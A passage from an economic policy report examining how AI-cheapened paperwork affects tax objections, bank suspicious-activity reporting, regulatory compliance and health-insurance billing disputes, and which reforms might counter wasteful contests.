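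The Dutch case concerns the values municipalities assign to homes for tax purposes. Owners can object, and companies do it for them for a fee. Suppose an objection saves the owner €30 in tax, and the municipality has to pay the company €200 for its work. The company then has a reason to object to every valuation it can plausibly challenge, whether or not the owners care. AI lowers the cost of each objection, but claims companies in other fields, such as compensation for delayed flights, were already sending template letters in bulk. Dutch lawmakers responded by stopping such companies from collecting fees on certain kinds of request. This removes much of the incentive for mass objections, and owners who think a valuation is wrong can still object.

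### How governments respond

Governments responded explicitly to AI in 56 percent of the 84 cases, mostly with narrow measures or guidance that binds nobody.

| Response | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for officials | 25% | Brazil tries to detect AI-generated medical certificates |
| Friction | 17% | Japan blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation |
| Small redesigns | 15% | South Korea introduced a way to check whether a case number is real |

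Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain so far to be moderate. They found overworked staff and requests for larger budgets, but less disruption than earlier campaigns of mass comments had caused. They expect friction, such as a fee or a limit on requests, to stop most surges because it has done so before and takes little time to introduce, while a redesign can take years. But friction reduces access, since it mostly deters people who are poor or bad with computers, and in many countries charging for a welfare application is illegal. It also does little to limit the length of submissions. A limit of one letter per person wouldn't have helped with the German court letters that ran to more than 4,000 pages.

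Their evidence that these responses work is thin. They write that measures such as the Australian fee "appear effective", but elsewhere they say that the government had only considered the fee. They also acknowledge that they didn't measure whether any of the responses succeeded.

Hiring may not be enough if requests keep growing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, treats an agency's workload as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each takes to review. If the workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the staff gives an agency only 2.6 more years before it falls behind. Naito mentions that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, an increase the trade press linked to AI drafting.

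One extraordinary month doesn't establish a growth rate, though, and few workloads can grow by 30 percent a year forever. The number of people with a benefit to dispute is limited, and so is the number of tax returns if each person may file only one a year. The result also changes if reading takes fewer resources every year, because in Naito's model an agency never falls behind if its capacity grows by a larger percentage than its workload.

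Helping more eligible people claim benefits can also strain a budget. Britain plans its benefit spending around the share of eligible people who have claimed in the past. Suppose 80 out of every 100 eligible people claim £1,000 each, and AI helps the other 20 to apply. The extra £20,000 is a transfer to people already entitled to it by law, but the government must still find the money or cut the benefit to £800.

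### Why fear makes banks report too much

Companies usually send reports to agencies because the law penalizes them if they don't. American banks must file a suspicious-activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering. A bank that misses a case can face a large fine, while a bank that reports an innocent customer faces none. (Someone once reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.)

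*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) models an attentive bank that judges 90 percent of all transactions correctly. If 20 out of every 1,000 transactions are money laundering, the bank finds 116 suspicious, of which 18 are laundering. The other 884 look innocent, but two of them are laundering.

| What the bank reports | Reports | Laundering among them |
|---|---|---|
| Only suspicious transactions | 116 | 18, or about one in six |
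| Everything | 1,000 | 20, or one in fifty |

If investigators have time to look into 80 reports, they catch about 12 launderers in the first row and fewer than two in the second. If a bank reports every transaction, its reports are no more useful to investigators than picking 80 transactions at random.

Whether the bank does this depends on the fine and on the cost of a report. A transaction that looks innocent has a 2 in 884 chance of being laundering. If the government uncovers 1 percent of unreported laundering and the fine is $1 million, not reporting that transaction costs the bank an average of about $23 in fines. The bank would therefore report it if a report cost $5, but not if it cost $50. At the lower cost, the bank files 1,000 reports instead of 116. It spends $5,000 on them instead of $5,800, and the reports become useless.

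The government could lower the fine, but the bank also needs a reason to examine its transactions at all. Suppose examining each transaction costs $1.

| Cost of a report | Lowest fine that makes the bank pay attention | Fine above which it reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $38,000 | $2.2 million |
| $5 | $8,800 | $221,000 |
| 10 cents | $5,600 | $4,400 |

A fine of $100,000 would still work if each report cost the bank $5, but at 10 cents no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank check its transactions would also make it report all of them. Takáts predicted in 2006 that technology would cause this problem by making reporting cheaper. He proposed that governments charge banks for each report, and suggested that they could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the charge is only meant to make banks think before they file.

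The model assumes that a report can't convey how strongly the bank suspects a transaction. AI may make that assumption less realistic, because a bank's software could attach an honest estimate of suspicion to every transaction, and the government's software could sort a million of them in an afternoon. But a bank would hesitate to write "probably innocent" on a report that a prosecutor might later read out in court, so banks would also need some protection for honest mistakes.

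### What the records on bank reports show

Takáts found that early US data fitted the model. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold from 1996 to 2001, and banks filed more reports every year, but prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Prosecutions can fall for many other reasons, including a change of priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

Italian data are a better test because they follow individual banks. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones. This is consistent with the model, in which more pressure helps up to a point, and suggests that the Italian banks hadn't reached that point.

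*Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects suspicious-activity reports, says institutions filed 4.3 million of them in fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, a rise of about 4 percent a year. For calendar 2025, Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total, 4.1 million, but a faster increase of 8 percent. Neither series suggests that banks have started to report everything, even though FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025. But fiscal 2025 ended that September, so the figures largely miss the newest AI tools, and they don't show how many reports were drafted by software.

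It is harder to tell how many reports are useful. People under investigation in five FBI programs appeared in about 20,000 suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2025, 0.4 percent of the total. That is a minimum, because hundreds of other agencies use the reports and a report may become valuable years later. The tax agency's criminal investigators say 88.6 percent of the cases they opened had some bank report connected to the main suspect, but only 11.7 percent began with one. Large-scale criminals move a lot of money, so banks will have reported many of them whether or not the reports helped anyone. In a FinCEN survey, 91 percent of users called the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that too few people answered for the result to be fully reliable.

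Software already does most of the searching. In fiscal 2025, agencies ran 61.4 million searches through their own systems and 2.5 million through FinCEN's search tool. A search can finish without anyone reading a report, and FinCEN doesn't publish how many reports are read. In 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for awards, investigators had reviewed 16,172 reports, or about 437 per case. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 73 hours per case. AI that summarized the reports well could save much of that time, but it would also make it easier to tolerate unneeded reports.

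### Automated compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that AI will do many compliance tasks cheaply, so rules will cost firms less. They report that banks and other firms in the United States and Canada spend an estimated $61 billion a year complying with rules against financial crime, and that an average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labor costs on regulatory tasks. They focus mainly on rules for AI companies, and propose that a legislature could pass a rule now with an "automatability trigger", so that it takes effect only when software can do most of the work of complying. For instance, a duty to publish safety tests might begin once a company could prepare the report for less than $10,000.

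Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, goes further and expects AI to bring compliance costs close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier disagree because a rule can require more than paperwork. AI can fill in the certificates for steel used in a nuclear plant, but someone still has to make and inspect the steel. Quality requirements in nuclear plants add an estimated 23 percent to the cost of concrete and 41 percent to the cost of steel.

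Paperwork may account for less of the $61 billion than it seems. According to Takáts, FinCEN once estimated that a suspicious-activity report takes half an hour to three hours to complete. At three hours and $60 an hour, 4.8 million reports would cost about $860 million, less than 1.5 percent of the total. Most of the rest presumably goes to checking customers and examining transactions that never lead to a report. AI that only drafts reports would therefore barely reduce the total, but AI that could dismiss false alarms might cut it substantially, if supervisors let banks rely on it.

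O'Keefe and Frazier's figures measure what compliance cost before AI could do much of it, so they show potential savings rather than savings achieved. In a shorter article, LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, they concede that it is hard to say when automated compliance will arrive or how fast costs will fall until then. A trigger would also need someone to decide when the cost had fallen far enough, and the companies that know would have a reason to say it hadn't.

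### Whether cheap reporting leads to more rules

The objection is that regulators will ask for more once reports cost less. Suppose an agency ranks the questions it could ask a company by how much the answers are worth to the public. The first answer is worth $1,000, the tenth $100 and the hundredth $10. The agency asks every question whose answer is worth at least what it costs the company to provide.

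| | Questions | Company's cost | Value of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer costs $100 | 10 | $1,000 | $2,930 |
| Each answer costs $10, same form | 10 | $100 | $2,930 |
| Each answer costs $10, longer form | 100 | $1,000 | $5,190 |

With the longer form the company saves nothing, just as the parties save nothing in an open contest. But if officials use the answers, the public gains more than it would have if the agency had left the form alone. If they never look at the additional 90 answers, the company spends $900 for no benefit to anyone, and the whole saving from AI is lost. Whether longer forms are wasteful therefore depends on whether agencies can read them, which is why O'Keefe and Frazier want regulators to automate their own work too.

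Financial reports grew longer as typing and copying got easier. The average annual report that a Fortune 500 company filed with the US securities regulator went from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000, according to a count that Takáts cites. Companies also became more complicated over that period and investors demanded more information, so word processing may have contributed little.

Requirements can also grow without anyone deciding to expand them. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000. The threshold was the same in 2006, but prices have risen by roughly 60 percent since then, so the rule now covers transactions worth about $6,300 in 2006 dollars. Banks filed 21.5 million of these reports in fiscal 2025. When software fills in the reports, fewer bankers have a reason to complain about the threshold.

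Environmental reviews differ because the government writes them. A 2014 report that O'Keefe and Frazier cite found that American agencies took an average of 1,675 days to complete an environmental impact statement, at a cost of $250,000 to $2 million. AI could shorten the drafting, but it also helps the public comment. Schmitz and colleagues include comments on German environmental assessments among their 84 cases, and report that submissions became longer and more numerous. If an agency answers each objection in detail, the extra comments could take up the time it saved on drafting.

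The clearest recent evidence suggests that regulators can ask for less even as reports get cheaper to produce, at least under an administration that wants less regulation. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed letting banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities, to reduce what it called unnecessary burden (FinCEN, 2026). Treasury officials complained that existing systems too often measure success by the volume of policies and reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026).

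The same proposal could still raise expectations in another way. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026), it would count a bank's effective use of AI in its favor if the bank can show results. Once the largest banks show such results, examiners may begin to ask why a small bank doesn't, and within a few years they could start to require them.

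To find out whether AI increases or reduces wasteful paperwork, researchers would need to follow the same form for several years and record how many questions it contains, how many hours companies spend on it and how many of the answers officials use. American agencies already publish estimates of the hours their forms take. Those estimates would have to come from timing real companies, some with AI and some without, because an agency that wants to add a question has an incentive to assume that software will answer it without taking up companies' time.

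## Reforms, and whether AI makes them more or less likely

An agency can reduce paperwork by shortening its own forms, but in a billing dispute or lawsuit each side is trying to beat an opponent. A reform there has to change what the winner gets, how much each side may file, which facts they can dispute, what a decision costs, or which tools they may use.

The table applies five such changes to the earlier $10,000 dispute between a hospital and an insurer. AI has already cut each side's cost per document to $10, and the adjudicator spends $20 reading each one.

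| Change | Documents | Parties' spending | Reading | Total | Hospital's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 500 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 50% |
| Half as much money at stake | 250 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $7,500 | 50% |
| Limit of 25 documents a side | 50 | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 | 50% |
| Loser pays half the winner's costs | 1,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | 50% |
| Reading costs $2 a document | 500 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 | 50% |
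| Only the hospital may use AI | 91 | $1,650 | $1,820 | $3,470 | 91% |

Real disputes are more complicated than this one, so the direction of each effect matters more than its size. Making the loser pay the winner's legal costs doubles the cost of this dispute. Barring the insurer from using AI appears to keep costs low, but only because the insurer nearly gives up.

### Payment that depends less on the record

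PHTI concluded from its workshop that changing payment policy is the most effective way to lower administrative costs. If a more severe diagnosis or a higher visit level brought in less money, hospitals would have less reason to document it and insurers would have less reason to check it.

Suppose a practice bills 45 of every 100 visits at level 4, for $130, and the rest at level 3, for $100. Medicare could pay it the same total by setting a single rate of $113.50 for both levels, and nobody would gain by arguing for the higher level. But a practice with sicker patients, which bills 80 of every 100 visits at level 4, would lose $1,050 per 100 visits and have a reason to turn complicated patients away. Halving the gap between the two rates, instead of closing it, would halve both that loss and the reward for writing a fuller note.

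Paying insurers a fixed amount per patient involves the same trade-off. Paying the same amount for everyone gives insurers a reason to avoid sick people, but paying more for patients with more recorded illness, as Medicare Advantage does, again rewards insurers for recording more of it.

A general price cut barely weakens this incentive. Medicare's prices for doctors fall by 2.31 percent on January 1, 2027, as Littrell (2026) reports in *Medicare's final 2027 fee schedule cuts pay*. In the example, that narrows the gap between the two levels from $30 to $29.31. Practices that never bought an AI scribe take the same cut as those that did. In July, CMS (2026) proposed widening the gap by changing an add-on payment for complex visits from a flat amount to 16 percent of the visit's price, or $16 at level 3 and $20.80 at level 4.

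The new prices also include a 20 percent cut for office visits on the same day as a procedure. Medicare would pay $80 for a $100 visit, so doctors would gain less by documenting a separate visit. In its headline, CMS described the whole package as a way to "curb waste". The family physicians' association, AAFP, warns that the cut could make it harder for Medicare patients to get comprehensive care. For instance, a doctor could ask a patient to return another day so that Medicare pays the full price.

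PHTI's participants suggested a narrower payment cut, for practices whose level 4 and 5 billing suddenly rises. It would reach the practices that AI has most affected, but it would treat a practice that corrected years of omissions like one that inflated its bills, and it would miss a practice that raised its billing levels slowly. They also suggested that, in the longer term, payers could reset the value of each service to reflect how AI changes the work involved. Nobody seems to have measured how any of these payment changes affects the number or cost of disputes.

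Another idea from the workshop is to let doctors skip prior authorization in return for a lower price. Suppose an insurer pays $1,000 for a procedure and refuses eight of every hundred requests. It spends $45 reviewing each request, and the doctor spends $25 preparing it, so the paperwork for a hundred requests costs the two sides $7,000. If doctors accept $960 per procedure without a review, the insurer's total spending falls from $96,500 to $96,000. Patients also get the eight procedures that the insurer would have refused. If those are worthless and cost $600 each to perform, they use up $4,800 of the $7,000 saved. The main risk is that the offer would appeal most to doctors whose requests insurers usually refuse, and the insurer would lose money on those doctors.

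### Limits, fees and neutral experts

A limit on filings produces the largest saving in the table, and courts already limit the length of many filings. Proportionality rules save less if judges apply them in dollars. A judge who thinks a case justifies $50,000 of document review would allow 50,000 pages at $1 each, or 500,000 pages once AI cuts the price to ten cents. A limit in pages would preserve the saving, but it could exclude a page that matters.

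Fees reduce the number of disputes but not the number of documents in each one. Britain's employment tribunal fees cut claims by about two-thirds, and there is no sign that they deterred only weak claims.

Loser-pays rules, which make the losing side cover some or all of the winner's legal costs, discourage weak suits. If AI drafts a $10,000 claim for $200, a 5 percent chance of winning makes it worth filing. If a losing plaintiff must also pay the defendant's $5,000 in legal costs, the plaintiff loses more than $4,000 on average by filing.

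But once both sides have decided to litigate, each spends more because it expects the other to pay part of the bill. In the contest model, shifting half the costs doubles the number of documents, and shifting all of them removes the limit on spending unless the court caps what a winner can recover. The rule also deters people with good claims and little money. A tenant with a 60 percent chance of winning, for example, has a 40 percent chance of owing the landlord $5,000.

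Judges can also appoint one person to do work that each side would otherwise do separately. American federal rules let them appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides pay, or a special master, an outsider who manages complex parts of a case. Curl and colleagues suggest that a special master could settle arguments about AI-assisted document review that the parties would otherwise fight out in successive motions, but they don't estimate the savings. One neutral expert costs less than two partisan ones and has no client to please, but the parties may struggle to expose that expert's mistakes. Congress could require judges to make both kinds of appointment.

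### Electronic prior authorization and common rules

A clinic often doesn't know whether a treatment needs approval or which records the insurer wants. With electronic prior authorization, the clinic's software can look up both, send the records and receive the decision. Federal rules are phasing it in for Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans on the federal insurance marketplace.

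| Date | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | Decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days | In force |
| January 1, 2027 | Connect electronically with doctors' systems for requests other than drugs | Final |
| October 1, 2027 | Handle drug requests electronically and decide them within set times | Proposed |
| Two years after a final rule takes effect | Use one data standard for electronic requests (three years for small plans) | Proposed |

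The first two dates come from a May post by CMS (2026) and the others from an April proposal by CMS (2026). The proposed data standard would also apply to doctors, hospitals and private insurers outside these programs if they exchange requests electronically. It would let an insurer specify which records it needs, so clinics don't send more than necessary.

Few insurers are ready for the January deadline for electronic prior authorization. In a survey reported in TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026), one in ten had finished the work and 17 percent hadn't started. The project cost more than expected for 62 percent of insurers and less than expected for none. The 2024 rule doesn't require doctors and hospitals to connect their systems, and fewer than a tenth have fully done so.

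CMS estimated that the rule would cost insurers up to $1.6 billion over a decade, or about $160 million a year. PHTI estimates that each request costs both sides together $60–80, which puts the total for the 52.8 million requests to Medicare Advantage plans in 2024 at $3.2–4.2 billion. Cutting that total by about 5 percent would cover the insurers' expense, even without counting savings in Medicaid. The cut would have to be larger if costs keep exceeding expectations or if doctors' own expenses are large.

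The best early result comes from a pilot by the pharmacy company Optum Rx and the Cleveland Clinic, who reported 88 percent fewer appeals and 68 percent fewer denials for missing information. These figures are self-reported and come from one hospital system, and requests for drugs may be easier to automate than requests for surgery.

Shared data can establish what a patient's scan showed, but insurers also have different rules about what it must show before they approve care. PHTI cites a study of four large insurers that together required approval for more than 5,000 procedure codes, only 3 percent of which (about 150) required approval from all four. In AHA's comments on the April proposal, hospitals also complained about inconsistent requirements. Common coverage rules would remove more disputes than a common data format, but insurers could no longer set stricter rules in return for lower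 premiums, and a bad rule would affect patients of every insurer.

Some systems now check requests during the visit. If a doctor wants 18 sessions of physical therapy and the guideline supports 12, the software can offer immediate approval for 12 and list what the doctor must submit to get the rest. That could prevent a denial and an appeal, but doctors could also learn which wording gets all 18 sessions approved.

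Insurers can reduce paperwork further by dropping prior authorization requirements. In June 2025, more than 50 of them promised to do so and, by 2027, to answer at least 80 percent of complete electronic requests immediately. *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reports that a year later their trade group counted 6.5 million fewer authorizations, a reduction of 11 percent. At $60–80 each, that would save $390–520 million. But some insurers now say they won't carry out every part of the pledge, and patients and doctors told the reporters that little had improved. Both accounts could be true if insurers mainly dropped requirements for services they almost always approved.

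### AI for the people who decide

In the table, cheaper reading saves $9,000 without excluding anyone. The real-world evidence is more modest. AI made law students about a quarter faster in the trial with Los Angeles default judgments, and Curl and colleagues mention an early report that AI is helping Brazil's courts resolve cases faster.

The alternative is to pay for more people. Curl and colleagues cite an estimate by Arbel that moving all $2.7 billion of American civil legal aid to the $9.4 billion federal court system would raise its capacity by at most 30 percent, while handling an AI-driven surge in litigation would probably require doubling it. Moving the money would also leave poorer litigants without lawyers. Curl and colleagues think funding could come from elsewhere, such as a tax on companies that finance lawsuits.

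They oppose letting AI replace judges. The US Constitution probably requires human judges in federal courts, AI can invent facts, and whoever builds the software could influence its decisions. They also object on moral grounds. Accuracy alone wouldn't answer all these objections, because a losing party may accept a decision from an accountable judge but not from a program.

Private arbitration offers a way to test AI decisions on people who choose them. Someone facing a debt suit might prefer a decision within a week to years of waiting, and researchers could compare the results with those of human arbitrators. But legal scholars disagree about whether American arbitration law permits AI arbitrators, and many consumers agree to arbitration only because a company's standard contract requires it.

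AI adjudicators might also encourage more effort from the parties. A lawyer could test forty drafts on a copy of the adjudicator's software and file the one that wins, which isn't possible with a human judge. This is conjecture, but if it happened widely, parties would also compete at writing for the software, and the better-equipped side would have an advantage.

### Laws against denials by AI alone

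Several states now restrict how insurers use AI to refuse care, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). In Illinois, only a clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. Alabama requires insurers that use AI to consider the patient's own history, California requires periodic checks of the software's accuracy, and Texas lets its regulator inspect the system at any time. Federal rules already require a health professional to review medical necessity denials in Medicare Advantage. A commission that advises Congress on Medicaid has recommended a similar rule for that program, according to AHA.

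These laws raise the cost of a denial but not of an approval. If a clinician's review costs $45, an insurer has no financial reason to refuse a $40 service, even if the service is useless. It still has reason to review a $16,000 nursing-home stay. The laws therefore discourage small denials most. Their value for large denials depends on whether the clinician changes any decisions. A reviewer paid $180 an hour who signs each denial after ten seconds adds only 50 cents to its cost and probably gives it little thought.

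Hospitals may still use AI to write requests and appeals, which shifts outcomes in their favor whether or not their claims are good. Bills introduced in Missouri and Indiana in 2026 would extend the imbalance to billing by restricting insurers' use of AI to lower a visit's billing level but not hospitals' use of AI to raise it. PHTI's participants proposed requiring hospitals to disclose when AI helped choose a billing code.

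A limit on only one side can still be fair if the sides start out unequal. Patients in Medicare Advantage plans appeal fewer than one in eight denials, so slowing the insurer down may reduce the imbalance between them.

Nobody seems to have measured whether denials fell in the states with these laws. Federal law exempts most self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself. Researchers could therefore track the same insurer's denials in the same state for plans that the law covers and plans that it doesn't, provided the insurer doesn't treat them all alike. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans, so the laws don't cover many of the people they seem to protect. Some of these workers may benefit from voluntary promises. Amazon, Google, Meta and other employers agreed in October to reform prior authorization in their own plans (LaPointe, 2026, *5 major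 companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations*).

Congress could also override the state laws. The Trump administration wants national standards to replace state AI rules it considers cumbersome, though it would keep general consumer protections. KFF says it is unclear whether the insurance laws would count as cumbersome AI rules or as general consumer protections.

### How AI could entrench bad rules

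A rule is entrenched if it survives even though most of the people it affects would be better off without it. AI could help entrench a rule by reducing the cost of complying with it. If a coverage rule costs a hospital $1 million a year, its managers have a reason to complain to legislators. If software lowers the cost to $200,000, they may turn to something more urgent, even though the rule still wastes that $200,000 a year, along with whatever insurers and patients spend.

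An American Hospital Association article comes close to describing this. It reports that a growing number of hospitals see automation as the way to deal with rising denials if insurers don't keep their promise to reform. But hospitals can buy software and demand reform at the same time, and the association does both.

Companies that sell the software could also come to depend on the disputes. AI scribes were first sold as a way to save doctors time, but sellers now also promote them as a source of revenue, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026). A company that charges for each appeal, or takes a share of the money recovered, would lose business if insurers and hospitals had fewer disputes. The contractors in Medicare's prior authorization pilot already earn a share of the spending they prevent. It is reasonable to guess that such companies will lobby against simpler rules, but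 nobody seems to have added up what they spend on lobbying or examined which side they take. A company that charges a flat subscription would have less reason to care how many disputes there are.

Easier compliance could encourage insurers, like agencies, to ask for more. Four insurers' separate requirements are a heavy burden for a clinic that works by telephone and fax, but software can keep track of forty sets. Insurers that have spent heavily on connecting their systems for electronic prior authorization may also be reluctant to stop requiring approvals. That is also conjecture, and the reported 11 percent reduction is evidence against it so far.

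### How AI could end them

AI could instead make reform more likely by making the waste harder to ignore. People tolerate a slow exchange of letters between two offices more easily than paying for an automated dispute between two programs. "It has never been this bad for patients," Greg Murphy, a Republican congressman and physician, told Sausser and Rayasam. Higher premiums would add to the pressure for reform, because employers and voters notice them even if they never see an appeal.

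Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* argues, more boldly, that AI could weaken the interest groups that block reform. It draws on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small groups with a shared interest organize more easily than the public and gradually fill the law with favors for themselves. Its example is Germany's tax code, whose complexity gives tax advisers clients and a reason to oppose simplification. If AI does the advisers' work for almost nothing, they lose the income that pays for their lobbying, and reform becomes possible. The essay presents no data, and it concedes that advisers would fight back first, perhaps by asking the government to require that a human professional approve every AI-prepared return.

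Another gap in the argument is that cheaper tax returns also weaken the demand for reform. Suppose a thousand taxpayers each pay an adviser €300, and advisers spend 2 percent of their income on lobbying, or €6,000. If AI cuts the fee to €30, lobbying falls to €600, but each taxpayer would now save only €30 from a simpler tax code. Both sides have a tenth as much at stake, which favors keeping the complex code because existing law stays in place unless someone changes it. Tax software makers could also take over the advisers' lobbying.

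Experience with legal services supports the prediction that established businesses will fight back, though they don't always win. Utah and Arizona loosened the rules on who may own law firms or offer legal help. Lawyers and business groups then asked both states' supreme courts to limit the changes. Arizona's court kept them, and the number of approved providers rose from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah's court tightened its requirements and the number fell from 39 to 11, although the state's regulator had received only twenty complaints, according to Curl and colleagues. Laws that require a clinician to make denials resemble the human stamp in the essay, but they may also protect patients, so they are weak evidence that anyone was defending their income.

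### Which reforms AI has prompted so far

The evidence on where the money goes is thin, consisting of informed opinions rather than spending totals, but it suggests that AI will entrench the current system. Suhas Gondi, a physician and health executive, told Axios that hospitals have mostly adopted tools that raise billing, and insurers tools that "allow them to fight back". He added that when a few large companies dominate a market, they keep savings as profit instead of lowering prices. Caroline Pearson, who directs PHTI, said that nobody currently has an incentive to use AI to reduce friction in the system.

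The history of recent reforms offers a somewhat better test.

| Reform | When it began | What it changes | Did disputes over AI prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower pay for same-day visits | Proposed in 2018, final in 2026 | The money at stake | No, the idea is older |
| Electronic prior authorization | Final rule in 2024 | Access to facts | Mostly not |
| Insurers' pledge | 2025 | The number of requests | Unclear |
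| State limits on AI denials | Recent years | One side's tools | Yes |
| Missouri and Indiana bills | 2026 | One side's tools | Yes |

Disputes over AI have so far led mainly to rules about AI, while the reforms that change payment or share data started for other reasons. This pattern fits the view that AI does not change the underlying rules. But reform is slow, and AI billing disputes have been prominent for perhaps two years, which is too soon to expect a new payment system. Henry's *2027 proposed Medicare fee schedule* and Littrell report that CMS dropped the same-day cut after physicians objected in 2018 and adopted a version of it only eight years later.

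Disputes over AI may also be speeding up older reform proposals. PHTI's participants, from both hospitals and insurers, generally supported adjusting prices in response to AI. But they spoke anonymously, and in public each side mostly favors reforms that the other would pay for. Hospitals ask insurers to simplify their coverage rules, and insurers cut hospitals' payments. Some insurers have already paused or withdrawn automatic downcoding after doctors and state regulators objected. Each side would gain something if insurers adopted common coverage rules and hospitals accepted payments that rise less with the severity they record, but no joint proposal of that kind seems to have emerged.

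The insurers' pledge has at least begun to become law. A CMS table matches its promises to final and proposed federal rules. Current rules require insurers in federal programs to publish only percentages for certain prior authorization measures, and the April proposal would make them publish the number of requests too. The counts would help show whether prior authorization is becoming more entrenched, because percentages can hide a rise in requests. If requests per member rise after the electronic connections open in January, insurers will probably have used the cheaper process to require prior authorization more often.
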